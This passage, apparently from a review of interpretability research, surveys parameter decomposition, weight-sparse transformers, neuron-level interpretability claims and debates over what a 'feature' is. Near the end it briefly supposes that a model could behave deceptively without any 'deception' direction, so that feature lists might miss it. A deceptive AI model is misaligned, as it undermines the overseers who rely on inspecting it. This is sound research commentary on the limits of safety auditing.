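Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They divided each weight table into rank-one parts, called subcomponents, which take far less memory. A table of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part of it needs only 3,840 numbers. They also defined a subcomponent's importance on an input as the extent to which one can't remove it, and trained a small network to predict this importance, $g_c$, as a number between 0 and 1. During training, they multiplied each subcomponent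 by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the network's output the same. It therefore tests many combinations of removals without anyone having to fix the number of active parts.

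The new method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the old method had failed. It also avoided making components too short. But a mechanism can consist of several subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues could group them only because they already knew what the mechanisms were.

### Small transformers

In a transformer, a part's importance at one token can depend on other tokens. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, therefore gave the network that predicts importance access to the whole sequence. They first decomposed a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. A special token appeared twice in each sequence, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it the first time, which is the task induction heads perform.

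The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. It used one subcomponent for each query and key table and one for the first layer's value table. The second layer's value table needed 11, with about five in use at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention patterns in the first layer differed noticeably, so matching the output didn't guarantee matching every step.

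They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 active subcomponents, two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these three in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the intervention affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse. This is good evidence that the effects were specific. However, two sentences leave parts of the weights unused, and a decomposition could use those parts for computations the original model does not perform. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this.

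### A language model in 10,000 parts

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They had found that removing subcomponents at random during training often misses the most damaging combinations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the removals of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that disturb the output most, and training then reduces the disturbance. They also penalised subcomponents that are important too often, because a single rank-one subcomponent can otherwise combine two unrelated jobs.

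They divided the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and 205 mattered for a typical token. With all subcomponents present, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the ones that mattered for each token, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Using only these subcomponents therefore preserves much of the model's behaviour but loses a substantial part of what it learned.

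Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, the subcomponents increased the loss less than the transcoders did, whether they counted units per weight table, units per MLP layer or individual parameters. But they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, although the subcomponents still performed better when the test differed from training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that parts of the weights give a more compact description than latents.

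The method has a clearer advantage on splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the method regularly used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

For example, suppose a decomposition of the table that doubles its input has one part for each axis and a third for inputs along the diagonal. On (1, 1), the third part alone could write the correct output, (2, 2). But the other two parts together also write (2, 2), so the output is (4, 4) when all three are present. The method requires the output to stay the same whether or not the unneeded parts are present, so it can't add the third part. The number of parts therefore depends much less on the researcher's choice of size. Dependence on that choice was one of the main objections to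 latents.

To test how easy subcomponents and latents were to interpret, researchers showed a language model examples that activated a unit, along with one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial removals to narrow the subcomponents to those needed for this prediction, then drew an attribution graph. The graph has 150 subcomponents and two main pathways.

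One pathway begins at "princess", where a subcomponent in the first MLP layer responds to the word and passes information to another that responds to female names and words about women, as well as to some unrelated contexts. Attention in the fourth layer then moves this information to "lost", where an output subcomponent makes "her" more likely. The query and key subcomponents that direct this attention are active on almost every token, so this step relies on the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token. Removing the output subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his".

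The other pathway begins at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to verbs and activate two in the third, which make object pronouns more likely. Together, the pathways supply the kind of word and its gender.

The researchers also looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make the prediction with everything else removed. Six were enough, and they followed nearly the same two pathways. With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the complete model. But when the search procedure chose which of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The rest of the model therefore contains pathways that favour other words, and the six don't explain what normally suppresses those pathways.

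This is a serious warning for any method that identifies a circuit by deleting as much as possible, since a short explanation may show only what is sufficient in isolation. The larger graph is much more robust, but it is still incomplete, because adversarial removals reduced the probability to 0.443. The researchers also did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

A similar sentence about a prince gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, which included 95 of the 150. The smallest set for the prince sentence also had six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his", so male pronouns may be the default, which evidence of a woman overrides.

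### Attention computations spread over several heads

Attention heads are a natural unit to study because the architecture separates them. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found that none of the query and key subcomponents in the second layer lay entirely within one of its six heads. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between tokens, one can write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

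$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c \cdot u'_{c'})\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $v_c$ and $u_c$ belong to a query subcomponent, and $v'_{c'}$ and $u'_{c'}$ to a key subcomponent. All heads share the reading vectors $v_c$ and $v'_{c'}$, but each head has its own section of $u_c$ and $u'_{c'}$, so a single query-key pair can direct attention in several heads at once.

One head in this layer places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so it would usually be called a "previous token head". The decomposition traced this behaviour to one query and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so spreading the behaviour over several heads may let the model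 copy more information than one head could.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and other text boundaries. Several heads use this pairing to attend back over different distances. Another query subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This detector is crude, since it can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

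These results are good evidence against treating a head as a single unit, because one head takes part in several behaviours and several heads contribute to the same behaviour. The removal experiment supports this most directly for attention to recent tokens.

### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of these subcomponents, keeping what it reads but changing what it writes to strongly favour the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

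They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight table. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on other text. With 947, it had fewer on both. The researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case. The edit is therefore evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does, but not that knowing a network's parts is yet the best way to change the network.

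### A method that ties the weights to activations

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) agree that the parts of the weights matter but think that studying them apart from activations was a mistake. A table of weights can be divided in many ways, and activations show which divisions the model's inputs use. Adversarial decomposition uses activations only indirectly, by measuring how removing parts changes the model's final output. In a deep model, that signal has to pass back through many layers to reach the table being studied.

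Their method trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one parts together. Each latent has its own part of the weights, which is switched on exactly when the latent is active:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Here $g_c$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat{y}$ match the table's output, $Wx$, and makes the latents reconstruct the activations in the residual stream. Each part therefore reads or writes an associated feature.

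Cao and colleagues tested several methods on one weight table from each of three models. Their scores on the intruder test were as follows, where guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to activations | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Adversarial decomposition was at best barely better than chance on the two larger models. Also training it to match the table's output raised its scores only slightly. In an editing test, Cao and colleagues removed the parts most closely linked to a chosen latent of a separate autoencoder. On Qwen-3-8B, removing parts found by their own method concentrated the effect on that latent 6.7 times as well as removing randomly chosen parts. The figure for adversarial decomposition was 0.9 times.

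Cao and colleagues' results are the most direct challenge to the claim that adversarial decomposition finds a network's mechanisms, although they developed a competing method. They used the same basic sparsity penalty for adversarial decomposition on all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as one of the most sensitive. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically and report that their conclusions held. Their editing test measures success by autoencoder latents, which favours methods trained on activations. Even so, adversarial decomposition's near-chance scores on the intruder test are hard to dismiss.

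Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 Small. They examined how the model completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, for which other researchers had already identified the attention heads involved. Some of the parts they found matched the known roles of several of those heads, including detecting repeated names. Another head helps the model avoid the repeated name, and removing one query part and one key part from the weights largely suppressed its attention pattern. But some parts were too broad, such as one for tokens that follow any name rather than a particular one.

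To get these results, they dropped two of the four requirements: that the parts add up to the weights, and that the output survive every combination of removals. Training for these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. But these two requirements were the main reasons to think that the parts belong to the network rather than to a replacement for it. Without them, Cao and colleagues can describe a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition, and the contrast between units of representation and units of computation largely disappears.

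### How far the parts depend on the method

Whether a part counts as needed depends on which removals researchers consider. In the language model, removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts changes the output a great deal. An adversarial search for such combinations moved the output away from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps, by 3.8 after 80 steps and by 40 after 320.

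Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If 500 unused parts each add 0.01 to the output and another 500 each subtract 0.01, their effects normally cancel. An adversary could remove the 500 that subtract and shift the output by 5, even though none of them does anything useful. The researchers have no fully satisfactory rule for how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which removals people are likely to make in practice. This is a sensible way to choose a useful description, but it makes the list of needed parts depend partly on the researcher's purpose.

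Rank-one parts may also be too small. If the inputs to the doubling table point in every direction, any two perpendicular directions divide it equally well, and the natural unit is the whole table. The same would apply to a rotation that acts on a whole circle of features. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents, but its results depend on a setting that they did not tune carefully. It also groups only parts that are important at the same token, so it can miss links between the query and key parts of an induction head. The simplicity requirement has a related problem. Rank applies to one table at a time, so the same computation can seem more complex if it spans two layers.

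The approach assumes that networks are modular, using different parts for different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add that this requires accepting, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The researchers could say in advance what the mechanisms should be in the toy networks, but they can't do this for a language model. The largest language model they have decomposed this way is very small.

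Even a correct list of parts would not fully explain the computation. An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them. To work out the rule in an MLP layer, researchers still have to understand what happens at the neurons, where the contributions of many parts combine.

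## The renewed case for neurons, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several groups went back to using neurons as their units. Work on language models suggested that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata made the strongest claim in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its legible parts. He had co-written "Zoom In", and he now argued that he and his colleagues had misread its evidence for superposition.

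### How many neurons a circuit needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with latents by the size of the circuit that each needs to explain a behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is

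$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit's units left free, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If these give 5, 4.6 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit's units and left the others free, which should bring the score close to 0.

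Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, so they were about as small as circuits made of latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they treated the elements of an MLP layer's output as the "neurons". Those elements come after the layer's second weight matrix and have no privileged basis, and circuits made of them were about 100 times larger. The earlier comparisons also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's effect.

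Arora and colleagues then found small groups of neurons in Llama that correspond to the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They changed the model's answer by steering these neurons. Earlier work had used latents to find the same steps in Claude. A neuron circuit needs no error nodes, because neurons describe the layer exactly. These results are strong evidence that neuron circuits are small enough to study, at least for narrow behaviours, but they don't show that each of the 200 neurons is easy to interpret.

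### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed how networks are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few elements of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The zeros also make the stream's axes meaningful, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

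For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers deleted as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, and its main parts have only 41 in total, including those outside the circuit, so an analyst could plausibly have found it without starting from the task.

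A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, so the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error on long lists. Because the explanation predicted an unexpected failure, this result supports it much better than a plausible label would.

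At a fixed size, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models to remain extremely inefficient and probably never to match the best ordinary ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, but these results are preliminary.

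Even in the sparse models, some neurons in the circuits had other meanings outside the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This work shows that training can produce parts that are interpretable individually, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary networks already have them.

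### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, makes that stronger claim, which he calls a working hypothesis. He reinterprets both famous examples from InceptionV1, starting with neuron 4e:55, which seemed to respond to cats and cars. 高 (2026) describes the new evidence in a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

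InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs that the old method of feature visualization tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team changed the settings to keep the method close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for what most suppresses a neuron. By this method, neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

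This contradicts the earlier *What are polysemantic neurons*, which considers whether such a neuron might detect a shared property such as sleekness. It reports that researchers had tested this kind of explanation and found responses only to cats and cars. The foxes and fireboats are good evidence that the original description was too narrow. But the 2020 visualizations also showed furry cat legs, and it's less obvious how a V shape accounts for those. Drawings of plain V shapes at various angles would be a more direct test, as drawings of curves were for the curve detectors.

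The other example was the circuit in which a car signal spreads over several dog neurons. According to 高, tracing and ablation showed that these neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Cars and dogs both do, and later neurons separate them. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to represent a car. Superposition requires one that does, since storing a feature in a combination is useless if nothing recovers it. This is the only circuit of its kind he had seen, and he knows of no other published one.

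If he is right, the original example from a real network no longer supports the hypothesis. The toy models still show that superposition can occur. The example of three neurons that together pick out "social security" is also unaffected, but it shows only that a combination can be read and does not trace a circuit that reads it.

### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata explains most remaining polysemantic neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns one thing, then extends to something related, and then to something related to that. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another example, an image neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads along several paths, to other yellow things, to round things, and to dogs in fields, until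 it also responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the responses to rapeseed and broccoli might think the combination was arbitrary.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The neuron seems to have two meanings to someone who doesn't know about entropy, which rises in both cases.

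Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about several things:

- When a network has too few neurons, superposition puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, neurons become broader, so one might respond to all cars instead of one kind.
- Under superposition, a neuron's meanings need no connection to one another, because many other groupings would have worked almost as well. Under recursive generalization, one should be able to watch each new meaning grow out of an earlier one during training.
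- Under superposition, later neurons read features from combinations of neurons. Recursive generalization doesn't require this.

Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that training favours neurons with two meanings. Their argument shows that sharing a neuron can lower the loss, but not which meanings will share it, so it doesn't decide between the two views. A neuron that combines situations with similar next tokens reduces the model's accuracy less than one that combines unrelated situations, as Cammarata would expect.

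### Larger, smaller and modernised image networks

Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 looked incoherent because its architecture made the later layers hard to train and the visualization tools were weak. He trained a modernised version with the same size and training data, using architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He considers 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons in this version easily interpretable, whereas his team had found almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible, with coarser concepts in the smaller ones.

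高 reports that the new tools also greatly increased the share of interpretable neurons in the original InceptionV1, so the architecture can't account for the whole difference between the old and new percentages. A fair comparison would have the same people judge neurons from both networks with the same tools, without knowing which network each neuron came from. Elhage and colleagues used blind ratings of this kind for Softmax Linear Units but still lost confidence in the ratings because they relied on strong activations.

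In a more direct test, Cammarata cut InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. InceptionV1 has no residual stream to carry information around the layer, so everything had to pass through these 10 neurons. If lack of space causes superposition, each neuron should have responded to a mix of unrelated features, but Cammarata reports that all 10 were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing 10 detectors for particular angles, and two responded to round shapes.

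This result fits recursive generalization well, but it's weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves and round shapes are common in photographs, so we would expect fairly clean neurons here based on the toy networks too. Rarer features are more typical of late layers, so Cammarata's smaller networks, whose late layers apparently stayed legible too, are the better test.

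### Neurons in large language models

Many current language models use neurons that are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each has two lists of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that the layer reads and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. If $g \cdot x$ is 3, SiLU gives about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when $u \cdot x$ is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles.

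In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

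Some of the apparent extra meanings came from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic also detected when the next word would be "boat", which explained many of its seemingly unrelated activations. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each token. The neuron also activated weakly on other voyages and steam engines, so whether it has one meaning depends partly on how weak an activation one counts.

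*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, gives more systematic evidence. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of each MLP layer into groups of neurons called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent.

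Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it in three ways:

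- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73 percent of the damage from deleting the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered.
- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

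The first test is fairly easy to pass, even with a vague description. "American places" would describe the Colorado neuron poorly, but it would still distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. The second test is harder to pass with a vague description because the predictions have to be right at particular tokens and strengths. Passing it is therefore better evidence that the descriptions are specific, although the test covers only strong activations.

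### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Other researchers study what a neuron does rather than what activates it. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret that vector. In their example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

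In the samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Some consistency is guaranteed even in a random network, because the neuron's vector is fixed and every activation of the same sign pushes in the same direction. But the fixed vector also usually seems to stand for one concept, which is not guaranteed.

This standard is weaker than the original, because it allows a neuron to have many unrelated causes. It may be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with neurons as with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

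### Objections about measurement

The most basic objection is that almost any two meanings can be connected given enough steps. Rapeseed and broccoli, for example, belong to the same plant family, both grow in fields, and can both look like clusters of small round shapes. A story of gradual growth is therefore convincing only if researchers record the steps during training, preferably after predicting them. They could also check how often people invent an equally good story for a random direction.

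One of the hardest cases for recursive generalization is a neuron, reported by Bricken and colleagues, that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The account would have to connect these through a series of related steps.

Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on the thresholds and on what counts as a single thing. He considers the exact figure less important than why certain things share a neuron. When asked whether cleanness could become a standard measure, he replied that it would not be hard, and suggested scoring networks through steering, ablation and blind detection. Such a score would answer part of the objection, because it would depend less on whether an explanation sounds plausible.

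inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons the model needs on a token if the loss may rise by 2.9 percent. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

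These figures are compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues needed only enough neurons to choose between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai tried to preserve all of the model's predictions. The figures also show that even a small percentage of a model's neurons can be far too many for a person to read on one token.

The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent excluded an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the share was about 18 percent under the same rule, or 12 percent when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other models divided into experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens from the router will look selective even if it makes few distinctions of its own. The study had not yet tested whether this was also true of Goodfire's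 model.

Descriptions also depend on the text researchers use to test them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron may have one meaning on ordinary text and another on text nobody thought to try. For example, a small sample might never reveal that the Colorado neuron responds to tornadoes. The passages Tigges and colleagues generated go beyond an existing collection of text, but the model wrote them from the neuron's description, so they are unlikely to reveal a meaning the description left out.

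### Why the residual stream still needs directions

Neurons would not be enough to describe a whole transformer even if every MLP neuron were perfectly interpretable. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, and it has too few dimensions for all the MLP neurons' output vectors to be orthogonal, so their signals interfere.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. She also points out that adversarial parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in a model's MLP layers than those layers have neurons. That evidence comes from one small model and depends on the decomposition being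 right.

Neurons may still help interpret the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The output vectors could therefore serve as a list of meaningful directions without training a dictionary. But attention heads also write to the stream, and the list alone wouldn't show which neurons had produced a given vector.

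Facts raise a similar problem. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. A model can therefore store more facts than it has neurons by using different combinations of them. Although the neurons are readable, the unit that corresponds to a particular fact is still a combination of neurons.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need more than one kind of unit. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, while the residual stream will need something like blocks of directions and attention will need parameter decomposition.

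### What a return to neurons would concede

If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building dictionaries for MLP layers to solve a problem that those layers mostly didn't have. Reconstruction errors, feature splitting and absorption would then come from the dictionary, which is itself a second network, rather than from difficulties in understanding the original one. Neurons would also be more selective than dictionary latents, the reverse of the usual comparison. 高 reports that, in Cammarata's tests, the latents responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

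There is evidence against going that far. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that dictionaries split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into latents with clearer meanings. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a blind rater also found latents much easier to interpret than neurons. Cammarata's argument is much weaker against dictionaries trained on the residual stream, such as those Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI used on GPT-4.

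The dictionary work also produced results that didn't depend on its units. For example, researchers found the intermediate step in the questions about state capitals using either latents or neurons. Arora and colleagues traced their neuron circuits by holding the nonlinear steps fixed, as researchers had done with transcoders. Returning to neurons would mean giving up the hope of finding one part for each meaning, because a neuron with several modes, though exact and easy to find, can still be divided.

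## The argument that "feature" names no single kind of thing, 2024 to 2026

By 2026 researchers had used the word "feature" for single neurons, directions, dictionary latents and whole curves. They may have been describing one kind of thing more accurately as their tools improved. If the word instead covers several kinds of thing, even much better tools would not find a single fundamental unit.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

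Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in August 2024 that researchers were assuming more than they had shown. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he separated three claims:

- The weak claim is that networks represent some of their variables as directions.
- The strong claim is that they represent all of them this way.
- The monosemanticity assumption is that each of these variables has a single meaning, which a person can understand in isolation.

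Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak claim, and he worked on sparse autoencoders himself. But finding many meaningful directions doesn't show that a network contains nothing else. The difference matters most to anyone hoping to prove a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. A complete list of directions would be a complete description of the model only if the other two claims were also true. The weak claim is enough for finding examples of worrying representations.

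Smith doubted that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it's unclear whether a network should represent it separately or as a variation on "dog". Larger dictionaries don't settle this, because they can learn a separate latent for each of nine coloured shapes when the network represents only three colours and three shapes. Smith compared this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system. A catalogue of latents could likewise become more precise while making it harder to see how the pieces combine.

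A variable can also be simple but have no meaning outside the program. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which may not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the text that activates it would probably find no common property. The strong claim could therefore be true even if the monosemanticity assumption is false. Smith offered this as a possibility and had no clear example from a language model.

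Smith had seen a milder problem in small Pythia models. Some latents helped a circuit track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most suggested something narrower. He concluded that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ between circuits. Anthropic's two latents for "green" later illustrated more clearly why use matters, since they had similar examples but different functions.

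### Knowledge without a representation

Smith's case against the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea that a system can compute only with what it explicitly represents. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board. But choosing a move on the mental board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so the picture alone doesn't explain the choice. If every step required the player to consult a further representation, the process would never end, so at some point the player must be disposed to act in the right way without consulting one.

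A network might have what Dennett calls tacit knowledge of how knights move in chess. Its circuits and rules of thumb would together produce correct moves, though none of them represents the rule. On this view, circuits are more fundamental than features, which are by-products of some circuits.

The chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, shows that tacit reasons are possible. If it chooses one move over another because a very deep search gave better results, it must represent the decision but may not represent the reason in any single place. However, the search is an explicit part of AlphaZero's design, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

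The Othello model is a less clear-cut case. Besides the directions that represent the board, it probably uses simpler rules to find legal moves late in the game, and nobody has shown that those rules have their own directions.

Tacit knowledge would also make a missing feature weaker evidence that a model lacks the corresponding behavior. Smith pointed out that bacteria behave in ways that promote their reproduction without representing that goal. A model could similarly behave deceptively without a direction for deception, so even a complete list of its directions might not rule deception out.

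### Two properties, four objects or twenty pictures

Researchers also use "feature" to mean different things in different contexts. When asked for a definition, they often say that features are the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. When they report results, they usually mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work such as "Toy Models of Superposition", features are numbers that the researchers supply.

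Basic variables are hard to identify even in tiny networks. One much-studied network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers checked its MLP layer on every possible input and concluded that it multiplies sines and cosines, but they couldn't say how. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate two squares, because

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

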